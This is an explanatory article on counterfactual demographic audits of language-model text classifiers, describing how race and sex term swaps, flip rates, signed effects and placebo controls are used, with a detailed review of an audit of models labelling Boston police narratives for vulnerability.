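# Counterfactual demographic audits of language-model text classifiers: how race and sex effects on labels are measured and interpreted

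## What does a counterfactual demographic audit measure?

A counterfactual demographic audit tests whether a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, assigns a different label when the race or sex of the person in the text changes. The auditor takes an original text, called the base text, and makes copies that differ only in their demographic terms, called counterfactual versions. The classifier labels every version, and the auditor compares the labels. The cue is the feature of the text that indicates a person's race or sex. It can be an explicit term such as "Black male", a name, a pronoun, or a dialect.

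These audits have become more important because large language models now do much of the text classification that people once did by hand. For example, police officers write free-text notes on the incidents they attend, and researchers want to estimate how many of those incidents involve homelessness or mental ill health. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) seeks to produce such estimates from UK police logs. If a model flagged homelessness more readily in notes about men than in otherwise identical notes about women, the estimates would understate women's share of incidents involving homelessness, and adding more notes would not correct the error. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, audited several models for such effects using Boston police narratives.

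### How a language model assigns a label

A language model calculates which token is likely to come next in a text, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the calculation as a much enlarged logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model converts the input into a long list of numbers, h, which represents patterns in the text. For each token tᵢ in its vocabulary it also holds a list of learned weights, wᵢ. The probability of that token is then

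P(next token = tᵢ | text) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula also shows how a cue can matter. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes h, and a change in h can shift the probability of every possible next token, including the tokens that spell out a label.

A prompt, the written instruction that accompanies the text, turns a language model into a classifier. It usually defines the category and lists the permitted labels. In one homelessness prompt by Relins and colleagues, a statement that someone has nowhere to stay at night counts as positive evidence, being found asleep in public as inconclusive, and loitering where homeless people gather as negative. The model must write short notes with quotations from the police report, then classify the report in one word as positive, inconclusive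 or negative. A labelling configuration is one model combined with one prompt and its settings.

The same configuration can give the same text different labels on different runs, mainly because the software is usually designed to pick the next token by a weighted random draw (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the most likely token should in theory always be chosen. However, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count differences in wording, many of which would not change a label. Thinking Machines Lab, a company quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the variation at temperature zero to servers processing requests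 in batches whose size varies with the load.

Changes in computing conditions affect borderline texts most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they have a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. How often labels change between runs also depends on the model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies ten times at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B changed their labels most often, and the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models did so much less.

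Labels vary more when the set-up changes than when the same set-up is rerun. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Median kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 across three runs of an unchanged set-up. It fell to 0.76 when they changed the task design, for instance by presenting six tweets at once or asking for a confidence score. Labels also varied by model. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. An auditor therefore has to keep the model and task design fixed while changing the demographic cue, and the result is specific to that configuration.

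### One note in three versions

Suppose a police officer writes this note: "Officers found a woman asleep in a bus shelter at 3 a.m. She had two bags and a blanket and mentioned an early bus." A prompt gives the model a definition of homelessness and allows two labels, flag and no flag. The auditor makes a second version with "man" and "He", and a third with "person" and "They", which leaves the sex unknown. Only those two words differ between versions. The model labels each version ten times because its labels vary between runs. The counts below are invented.

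| Version | Words that change | Flags in ten runs | Difference from "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | woman, She | 4 | −30 percentage points |
| Man | man, He | 6 | −10 percentage points |
| Sex unknown | person, They | 7 | reference |

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 60% is an increase of 20 percentage points, or a relative increase of 50%.

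The size of an effect depends on the reference category, which is the version the others are compared with. With the same thirty labels, the woman's version is 30 points below the "unknown" version but only 20 points below the man's version.

Ten runs are also very few. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the cue had no effect. For 4 flags against 6, it is about 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so these runs give no good reason to think that "woman" and "man" lead to different labels. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, includes the true effect 95% of the time. The interval for the difference of −20 points between "woman" and "man" is roughly −63 to +23, so the results are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

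More runs would narrow that interval, but the result would still apply only to the note about the bus shelter. To learn how a configuration treats police notes in general, the auditor needs many base texts and a way to summarise the results across them.

### Flip rate and signed effect

Two summaries are in common use, and they answer different questions. Take 100 base texts, each with a woman's version and a man's version, and one label for each. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the woman's version receives a flag, and c the number in which only the man's version does. With n pairs in all,

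flip rate = (b + c) / n, and signed effect = (b − c) / n.

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose label differs between the two versions. The signed effect also counts the direction of each change, so opposite changes cancel. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, b is the number where only the woman's version is flagged and c is the number where only the man's version is flagged. A classifier with b = 6 and c = 6 has a flip rate of 12% and a signed effect of zero. A second classifier, with b = 1 and c = 7, has a lower flip rate, 8%, but flags the women's versions 6 percentage points less often than the men's. The second classifier is more worrying if the concern is whether women will be missing from the statistics, but the first is less dependable for the person in any one note. The signed effect can never be larger in size than the flip rate, but it can be zero at any flip rate.

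Audits of language models repeatedly report a signed summary called the average marginal effect (AME), which is the average change in the probability of a label, in percentage points, when a demographic term replaces the reference category.

Random variation affects the flip rate and the signed average differently. If the model flags a text with probability p, two independent runs on that text disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For the man's version of the bus shelter note, where p is 0.6, that is 48%. A raw flip rate therefore mixes the effect of the cue with random variation, and it is hard to interpret without the instability floor, the share of pairs whose label differs when the same text is run twice. In a signed average, random disagreements tend to cancel, so they make the estimate less precise but don't push it in one direction.

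Flip rates from different papers may not be comparable. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, counts the share of original texts for which at least one counterfactual version receives a different label. Suppose ten original texts have four counterfactual versions each, and four of the texts have exactly one version that receives a different label. The flip rate over all pairs of original and counterfactual texts is 4 in 40, or 10%. By Lohia's definition it is 4 in 10, or 40%, and adding more versions can raise this rate but not lower it.

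### From résumés to language models

The method is older than language models. Economists had long struggled to tell whether employers treated Black and White applicants differently, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided this problem by using fictitious résumés and randomly assigning them distinctively White or African-American names. In 2001 and 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 of these résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points (p < 0.0001).

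Their data also contain both summaries. Employers favoured White applicants in 8.4% of the advertisements and African-American applicants in 3.5%, so treatment was unequal in about 12% of cases and the net gap was about 5 points. Part of that 12% is noise, since each employer received different résumés under the different names, because an employer would notice the same résumé twice. A text audit can avoid this noise because a language model can process the same text under every name in separate requests, with no trace of the earlier ones.

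In a much larger successor study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a contact by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. These differences largely cancelled out in the average because some firms were more likely to choose women and others men, as J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* summarises.

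The word "counterfactual" came into the field from computer science. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair to an individual if its prediction would have the same distribution had that individual belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute, such as race, and X is everything else on record about the person. The arrow means setting A to a given value and letting the consequences follow. A word swap leaves those consequences out. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars, and members of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. If a driver had belonged to another race, the car might have been another colour and the premium might have been lower, so the insurer's rule fails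 the test. An auditor who changed only the race term in the driver's file would leave the car red and find no effect.

Later work often uses the term "counterfactual fairness" more loosely. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as an unchanged decision when race or gender changes and all other attributes stay constant, which is close to what a text audit tests. The survey also describes an "Unfairness Score", the fraction of people whose predicted label would change, which is the same measure as a flip rate.

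Tests on text followed soon after. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built 8,640 short sentences from eleven templates, so that a pair might differ only in "this man" and "this woman", and ran them through 219 systems that score the strength of an emotion from 0 to 1. Depending on the emotion, between 75% and 86% of the systems scored one gender consistently higher, though on average by no more than 0.03. Among the systems that scored anger, those with no significant average gender difference were more sensitive to the swap than those that scored women significantly higher. Their scores for single pairs moved by about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as far.

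Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the idea to classifiers that detect abusive comments. One such model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their measure averages the absolute difference |f(x) − f(x′)| between the scores of a text and its counterfactual versions. Like a flip rate, it doesn't show which version scored higher.

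With language models, this line of research returned to hiring. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other indications of race and sex. They reported signed differences relative to White and to male applicants, with confidence intervals. The eight models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now several generations old, but the design is still used.

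### The effect of a cue in a fixed text

A counterfactual demographic audit measures how changing a cue in an otherwise identical text affects the label that one labelling configuration produces. Bertrand and Mullainathan conceded a similar limit in a footnote, saying that their effects are technically about how a name sounds. Garg and colleagues likewise stress that they change words in a text, not the identities of actual people. This keeps the intervention well defined even for readers who doubt that a person's race could be changed while the rest of their life stayed the same.

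Whether the effect should be zero is a separate judgement that depends on the category. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a good toxicity classifier should label them differently. The bus shelter note is easier to judge because homelessness depends on where a person sleeps, and there is no obvious reason for the answer to differ between the woman's version and the man's.

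## What did the audit of Boston police narratives do and find?

Relins and colleagues audited their models as part of a larger study of whether language models could label police notes roughly as well as human coders. They found few statistically significant effects of race or sex, and the largest effect they reported was 5.4 percentage points. They released the paper in December 2024 and published it in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology* in June 2025. The audit results are the same in both versions.

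The study began from a gap in police statistics. One UK review estimated that 5% to 9% of incidents involve mental ill health, while a parliamentary inquiry received evidence that mental health calls take up 20% of police time. In a review of 15 North American studies, the share of calls involving people with mental disorders ranged from 1% when dispatchers recorded it to 9% when fieldworkers observed the encounters. According to the University of Leeds' *A New Approach to Measuring Police Involvement with Vulnerable People*, the study is part of a project that the UK's Economic and Social Research Council is funding until April 2027. The researchers used the Boston data to test a method, not to measure how common these problems are in Boston.

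### The narratives and the four categories

The Boston Police Department publishes records of its field interrogations and observations, which describe officers' encounters with members of the public. Relins and colleagues took the free-text narratives from June 2015 to December 2023, removed duplicates and dropped texts shorter than 200 characters, leaving 32,218 narratives with a median length of 81 words. The data carry a public domain licence, which allowed the researchers to send them to commercial language models and allows others to repeat the analysis.

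The narratives are terse and full of police shorthand, with names blanked out. In one published example, a woman told officers "that she has a drinking problem and is homeless". In another, a man pacing a street asked for directions to a station, then changed his story and said he hoped to meet a girl for drinks. He also said he was in Alcoholics Anonymous. The woman's narrative directly answers two of the study's questions, but readers have to infer whether the man has a drinking problem. Both narratives reveal the person's sex through pronouns, and neither mentions race.

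The researchers chose four categories: mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. Each researcher coded 100 narratives independently, then the team discussed the differences and wrote a codebook of definitions with examples. A narrative could be labelled positive, inconclusive or negative for each category. Inconclusive meant that the text suggested a problem but allowed another explanation.

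Some of these definitions are broader or narrower than their names suggest. In the codebook, alcohol dependence includes severe intoxication that affects a person's behaviour during the encounter, even without a history of heavy drinking, but excludes drunkenness at bars, parties and festivals. Substance misuse includes opioids, methamphetamine and crack cocaine, but excludes marijuana, MDMA and recreational cocaine. An effect on the "alcohol dependence" label therefore applies only to alcohol dependence as the codebook defines it.

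### Two prompts and three models

The team wrote two kinds of prompt. The codebook prompt quoted the codebook's definitions word for word. The custom prompt began as a simple request to identify a vulnerability, and the researchers revised it whenever they saw mistakes in the output. Early versions produced too many positive and inconclusive labels, so the final wording required "unmistakable evidence" for a positive label. If a response did not end with a correctly formatted label, a script prompted the model to correct it up to three times and recorded the label as missing if that failed.

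The models were Llama 8B and Llama 70B, open models from Meta with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (learned numerical weights), and GPT-4o, a proprietary model from OpenAI. The researchers ran both prompts on the two Llama models but only the codebook prompt on GPT-4o, which made five labelling configurations. They did not refine a custom prompt on GPT-4o because it would have been expensive and they expected little benefit. They described GPT-4o as the state of the art at the time, but newer models have since superseded all three, so the effect sizes below come from an older generation of models.

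The prompts also define evidence differently. Under the codebook, attending AA is positive evidence of alcohol dependence only if the person is clearly still drinking or not in remission, while the custom prompt lists any discussion of AA as positive evidence. The man who mentioned AA could therefore receive different labels from two configurations even if both followed their instructions.

Before the audit, the researchers ran the four Llama configurations on 4,000 randomly chosen narratives. Each configuration labelled each narrative ten times per category, and the majority label became the consensus label. A narrative with no majority counted as inconclusive. Relins and colleagues give these consensus labels for alcohol dependence, as shares of the 4,000 narratives:

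| Configuration | Negative | Inconclusive | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, custom prompt | 94.2% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama 70B, custom prompt | 96.2% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama 8B, codebook prompt | 46.0% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama 70B, codebook prompt | 90.0% | 8.3% | 1.7% |

Switching Llama 8B from the custom prompt to the codebook prompt raised the share of positive labels from 0.5% to 26.5%. The labels also became much less stable across runs. Llama 8B labeled 90.5% of the narratives negative for alcohol dependence in all ten runs under the custom prompt, but only 12% under the codebook prompt. Anyone using Llama 8B for this task would have to choose a prompt before considering demographic effects of a few percentage points.

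### Agreement with human coders

To check the models' accuracy, two people with no experience of coding such narratives labelled 500 of them, chosen to include many likely positive and inconclusive cases. The two disagreed on between 9.8% of narratives (for mental ill health) and 23.6% (for substance misuse), and the research team settled the disagreements. The models rarely missed a narrative that the humans had flagged as positive or inconclusive, but they also flagged many that the humans had labelled negative. On the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect match, GPT-4o scored between 0.70 and 0.81 depending on the category, and Llama 8B with the custom prompt scored between 0.58 and 0.75. Negative labels were the most dependable. When GPT-4o labelled a narrative negative in all ten runs, the human label was also negative at least 98.9% of the time in every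 category.

Relins and colleagues therefore propose that models screen out the clear negatives and that people review the rest. Under this arrangement, a demographic cue matters most when it turns a flag into a negative label, because nobody reads the narrative again and the case is left out of the count. Human reviewers can correct the opposite mistake, in which a cue turns a negative label into a flag.

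### How the audit worked

The researchers selected 100 narratives for the audit, with the four vulnerabilities about equally represented. Each narrative had a single, clearly identifiable subject, so a change of race or sex could apply to only one person. The researchers recorded the subject's race and sex as described in the original text. They then used a script to have GPT-4o rewrite each narrative for every combination of three sexes (female, male, unknown) and five races (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, unknown). This produced 15 versions of each narrative, or 1,500 texts in total.

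Each race appears in 300 of these texts and each sex in 500. All five configurations labelled every text for all four vulnerabilities, which makes 30,000 combinations of text, vulnerability and configuration. According to the paper, the audit used the original method, which had ten runs, so it would have produced about 300,000 separate labels.

Each configuration checked every narrative for every vulnerability, so many narratives had little to do with the vulnerability being checked. For example, a narrative about a person sleeping in a doorway that doesn't mention drinking will probably be labeled negative for alcohol dependence in all 15 versions. Including such narratives shrinks the average effect. If a cue could change the label in only 25 of the 100 narratives, an average effect of 3 percentage points would correspond to 12 points among those 25.

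The researchers then combined positive and inconclusive labels into one outcome, here called a flag, and compared it with negative labels. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression for each vulnerability and configuration, 20 in all, which gave each base text its own baseline. From each regression they calculated six average marginal effects, one for each of the four named races and two named sexes, relative to "unknown". With 120 effects to test, a few would probably look significant by luck, so the researchers adjusted the p-values with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, a stepwise rule that limits the chance of even one false positive. They treated an effect as significant if its adjusted p-value was below 0.05.

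Combining the labels fits the screening proposal, since people would review both positive and inconclusive cases. But the regression would record no difference if a model labelled the White man's version positive and the Black man's version inconclusive. Such changes are quite possible, because the custom-prompt configurations often disagreed with the human coders about whether a case was positive or inconclusive.

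The regressions also estimate the effects of race and sex separately. They give one effect for "Black" across the female, male and unknown versions, so an effect confined to Black men would be diluted. If the model flagged Black men 6 points less often and treated every other combination alike, the estimated effect for "Black" would be only about 2 points. The 15 versions could be used to test such combinations, but the published regression has no term for them.

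### The effects

Relins and colleagues found no consistent pattern across configurations or vulnerabilities, and few effects remained significant after the correction. The largest was a 5.4 percentage point difference between "Asian" and "unknown" race when Llama 8B labelled alcohol dependence with the custom prompt. The paper's text doesn't give the direction of this effect, but it reports that this configuration tended to flag alcohol dependence more often when race was unknown, which suggests that "Asian" lowered the rate. On 300 texts describing an Asian person, 5.4 points is about 16 texts.

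GPT-4o showed little or no demographic effect in most cases, and its two notable effects also concerned alcohol dependence. It was 2.81 percentage points less likely to flag a text when the person was Black than when race was unknown, and 1.99 points more likely when the person was male than when sex was unknown. These differences amount to about 8 of the 300 texts describing a Black person and 10 of the 500 describing a man. The paper recommends investigating both effects further because GPT-4o was otherwise consistent and performed best overall.

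Neither figure is a gap between two named groups. The Black–White difference for GPT-4o also depends on the effect for "White", and the male–female difference on the effect for "female", but the paper's text doesn't report either effect. The choice of reference also affects the paper's interpretation of the homelessness results, where Llama 70B with the custom prompt flagged narratives 2.07 to 3.44 points less often for every named race than for "unknown".

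### What the authors concluded

The authors see "broad reassurance" in these results. They describe the influence of sex and race as minimal "beyond those expected by chance" in the abstract, and call the significant effects generally small, at less than 5%, in the discussion. The 5.4-point effect slightly exceeds that figure, but they consider it likely negligible given how much labels already vary between runs.

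The researchers caution that small effects could add up to meaningful disparities when a system processes very large numbers of records, so they want continued monitoring and a fresh check in each new application. They also consider the models unsuitable for deciding individual cases without human oversight, because even the best configurations labeled the same narrative inconsistently across repeated runs.

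The audit is most reassuring about large effects. An effect of 20 or 30 points on any of the four labels would have stood out in this design, and the audit found nothing close to that. The conclusion about effects of two or three points depends much more on details of the analysis, several of which the paper leaves open.

### What the paper leaves unclear

The most important open question is how the ten repeated labels entered the regression. The researchers may have used one consensus label per text, giving 1,500 observations in each regression, or all ten labels, giving 15,000. The formula refers only to "observation i in narrative j", which fits either reading. Ten labels for the same text are not independent evidence, especially when all ten agree. If the regression treated them as independent, the confidence intervals could be too narrow by a factor of up to about three (the square root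 of ten), and some of the significant effects might lose significance in a more careful analysis.

The paper also does not describe how GPT-4o's rewrites were checked. It states that the versions were identical apart from the demographic descriptors, but a language model asked to change a few words may alter others. For each narrative, one of the 15 versions should match the race and sex in the original. The paper does not explain whether that version was the original text or another GPT-4o rewrite. If it was the original, comparing it with the other 14 versions would also compare an officer's wording with GPT-4o's.

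Other gaps in the paper affect anyone who wants to repeat the work. It charts the significant effects but gives no count of them in the text. It identifies the Llama models by size but not by version, and one passage gives the sizes as 7B and 80B. It also gives no temperature setting.

The researchers have released data and code that could settle much of this. *VPFRC LLM Vulnerability Classifier Data* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024) lists a file of the 100 base narratives, a file of the coded counterfactual versions, the code that generated those versions, and the analysis notebooks. Another researcher could use these to compare each rewrite with its original word by word, and to fit the regressions to the consensus labels to see which effects remain significant.

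## How should the altered texts be written, and what do they signal?

Auditors usually make the altered texts by filling in templates, swapping words from a list, or asking a language model to rewrite the original, as the Boston researchers did. Changing the race or sex of a person in a text often changes its grammar or tone as well, and either can affect the label.

### Templates, word lists and rewrites

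A template is a sentence with a blank, such as "Officers found a ___ man asleep in a bus shelter." The auditor fills the blank with "Black", "White" or "Asian" and keeps every other word the same. This gives tight control, but templates are usually short and don't much resemble the texts the classifier will handle. Some of the filled sentences are also ones that hardly anyone would write. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted race terms into one-sentence job descriptions, turning a definition of a cartoonist into a definition of a White cartoonist.

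Word-list substitution replaces each listed term in a real text with its counterpart, for instance "woman" with "man" and "she" with "he". This keeps the detail of real writing but ignores grammar. "Her" should become "him" in "officers woke her" and "his" in "her bags", so a list with one entry for "her" will get one of them wrong. If the list omits "her", the altered note describes a man with "her bags". When a note also mentions a second woman, such as a friend who called the police, replacing every "she" changes the friend's sex too.

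A language model can keep an altered text grammatical and can also find indirect clues to a person's group. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's LaMDA model to remove references to particular groups from online comments. One comment argued that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women don't wear them. LaMDA replaced the headscarves with yarmulkes and the Muslim woman with a Jewish man. A word list that changed only "Muslim" would have left the headscarves in place. But LaMDA also changed the person's sex and corrected the commenter's grammar by adding a missing article. If a classifier labeled the two comments differently, the auditor could not tell whether religion, sex or grammar was responsible.

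### How often each method fails

Fryer and colleagues compared several methods on 200 comments that mention Islam. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced each one. An altered comment passed if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, kept roughly the same meaning as the original and deserved the same toxicity label. In the table below, deletion means removing the listed words without replacing them.

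| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam left | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Word-list substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Rewriting by LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Deletion often left gaps in the text. When one commenter complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", deletion left three empty pairs of quotation marks. LaMDA's rewrites were fluent but more often still referred to Islam.

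Word-list substitution was no longer ahead of rewriting for comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people. Both methods produced usable versions only 35% to 51% of the time, although the substitution figures are based on just 20 comments per topic. Some of these failures come from how people usually write. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" doesn't remove the topic, because people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender ones. LaMDA is several generations old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes, but an auditor still has to check for the same kinds of error.

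The method also affected the size of the measured effect. Fryer and colleagues used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier with scores from 0 to 1, to score the versions that had passed. Compared with the originals, the average score fell by 0.08 with substitution, 0.15 with rewriting and 0.17 with deletion. One likely reason is that the methods make different comparisons. The substitution list replaced Islam with Christianity, while deletion left no mention of religion.

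### Checking the versions

The simplest check is to compare each version with its base text word by word. Software can list every difference in seconds, and the auditor then confirms that each one is a demographic term or a change that grammar requires. For example, replacing "she" with "they" in "she was asleep" also requires changing "was" to "were".

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used a coarser check on real care notes from a London local authority. Rickman first removed notes that could not describe both a man and a woman, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and those that mentioned domestic violence. Llama 3 then changed the sex of the person in each remaining note, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and an "older lady" became an "older gentleman". Rickman then discarded every pair whose two versions differed in the number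 of sentences, or in the number of words in any sentence, not counting gendered words. This would catch an added remark, but not a one-for-one replacement such as "weak" for "frail".

Such filtering also narrows what an audit covers. Rickman kept 617 of the 2,030 notes that were long enough, after also removing duplicates and notes of more than 500 words. The results therefore apply to shorter notes that make sense for either sex. This design would not reveal whether a classifier treats men and women differently in notes about domestic violence.

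A word-by-word comparison lists only what changed, so it misses clues that should have changed but didn't. A note may now describe a man but still mention a women's refuge. Human reviewers can catch this. The four questions that Fryer and colleagues put to their raters transfer easily to police notes:

- Is the text fluent and consistent?
- Does it still refer to the original group, openly or indirectly?
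- Does it deserve the same label as the original?
- How close is it in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4?

The most important question is whether the rewrite changes the correct label. For example, changing "asleep in a doorway" to "resting in a doorway" weakens the evidence of homelessness and may make a different label correct.

### Unchanged rewrites

*RATE* (2024) presents a method for measuring how single attributes of a text affect a model's score. According to the paper, reviewers are better at confirming the intended change than at noticing small shifts in grammar or tone. These shifts matter when an auditor compares an original text with a rewrite, as may have happened in the Boston audit.

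The remedy is to pass both versions through the rewriting model. Before swapping the sex, Rickman asked Llama 3 to reproduce each note exactly. This corrected the spelling and punctuation, and Rickman used the corrected copy as one half of the pair. In *RATE*, the model rewrites the text to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back, and the researchers compare the two rewrites. If the model had changed only the attribute, the twice-rewritten text would score like the original. Its scores shifted, so the rewriting itself affected them.

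In an audit like the Boston one, GPT-4o should therefore write all 15 versions, including the one that matches the race and sex in the officer's text. The auditor can also compare the labels for that version and the original. Any consistent difference is due to the rewriting, since the person's race and sex are the same in both.

A simpler control runs one version again unchanged, which gives the instability floor. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, did this in a small pilot with a language model that makes a series of clinical decisions. The model made six yes-or-no decisions for each of four invented patients, 24 in all. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of the 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. Without the repeat, the researchers write, the 6 changes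 would have looked like initial evidence of a demographic effect.

The same pilot shows how easily a control can go wrong. The model declined one prompt for the reference version, and its replacement added wording about the patients being invented. The other versions kept the old prompt, so the researchers could not attribute any difference in the two prescribing decisions to the patient description. The mismatch affects even the count of 5. They changed their software so that a repeated prompt always has the same wording.

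### Placebo changes

The auditor also needs a placebo, an edit of similar size that should make no difference to the label, because the instability floor doesn't show how labels respond to such edits.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses the word "standing" as a placebo, putting it in the same position as "White" or "Black". In one task, averaged over five models, adding "White" changed the F1 score by +0.025, "Black" by +0.102 and "standing" by −0.008. Subtracting the placebo's effect leaves +0.033 for "White" and +0.110 for "Black", so inserting an extra word does not explain the results. *ACE-Align* (2026) uses even more neutral placebos, changing "Respondent A" to another letter or altering the initial of a name, and finds much smaller shifts than when it changes a person's education. The placebo has to suit the category, so for a note about someone asleep in a bus shelter,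 "left-handed" could work but "standing" would be a poor choice.

A paraphrase can also serve as a placebo. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions where sex was irrelevant to the answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap and 14.1% of the time after a paraphrase of one sentence that changed the same share of tokens. The difference was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

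Auditors need to match the size of the edits they compare, because larger edits can flip more labels. In another test by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could manage their condition at home. As the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14%. An auditor can often add a race by inserting one word, whereas changing the sex means changing every title and pronoun. A higher flip rate for sex than for race may therefore reflect only the larger number of edits.

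Repeated runs cannot replace a matched paraphrase as a control. Yang and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of how models respond to changes in patients' sex and writing style. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated runs did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than a matched paraphrase did.

However, a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, so the demographic edit has to change more labels to stand out from it. Flip rates also don't measure the direction of a change. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the sex changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But when the person became a woman, the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of p/(1 − p), fell consistently,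 by about 0.5. Most biographies were too clear-cut for a shift of that size to change the answer. Near a probability of 50%, it would lower the probability of "professor" by about 12 percentage points.

For a signed effect, a placebo word in the same position is often more informative than a paraphrase. Paraphrases differ from text to text, so their effects tend to cancel in the average, but the word "Black" is the same in every text, so any effect it has that is unrelated to the person's race won't cancel.

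### Why White-labelled text scored badly

Kohankhaki and colleagues may have found such an effect in the word "White". They used three sets of templates, with more than 57,000 sentences in total, about six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White people. The models classified each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. Most of the models had 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each of these five times for the task. In a separate experiment, they prompted six models without that training.

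For each group, the researchers calculated how often a model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, then subtracted the average over all six groups. They did the same for sentences wrongly labelled positive. In the first set of templates, most of the trained models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labelled such sentences as positive less often. The prompted models mostly showed the same pattern.

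For each trained model and set of templates, the researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. White people were at one of these extremes every time for false positives and 58% of the time for false negatives. If the groups differed only by chance, any one group would be at an extreme about a third of the time. The gap in false negative rates averaged 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B but only 2.0 points for the newer Llama 3 8B.

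The researchers suggest that the models' apparent prejudice against White people is an effect of markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often leave "White" unstated, so a sentence about a "White cartoonist" is unusual, and the model may be responding to that. Templates about men and heterosexual people, whom writers also often leave unmarked, gave a similar pattern.

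This explanation remains a hypothesis. Testing it properly would mean training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often, which the researchers left for later because of the cost. Sentences about African Americans also often showed the same pattern, which markedness can't explain, because writers do tend to state when a person is Black. In addition, the templates contain three times as many sentences about American Indians as about White people, which suggests that the researchers used several terms for American Indians but only one for White people. Part of the result could therefore come from that one word.

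Either way, the finding makes it harder to interpret a comparison between Black and White versions. Suppose the word "Black" raises the rate of wrongly negative labels by 5 percentage points, and "White" raises it by 3 because it sounds odd. The audit would show a gap of 2 points and understate the effect of "Black". The problem may be smaller in police notes, where describing someone as White is less unusual, but Kohankhaki and colleagues did not test such texts.

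### Labels, names, pronouns and dialect

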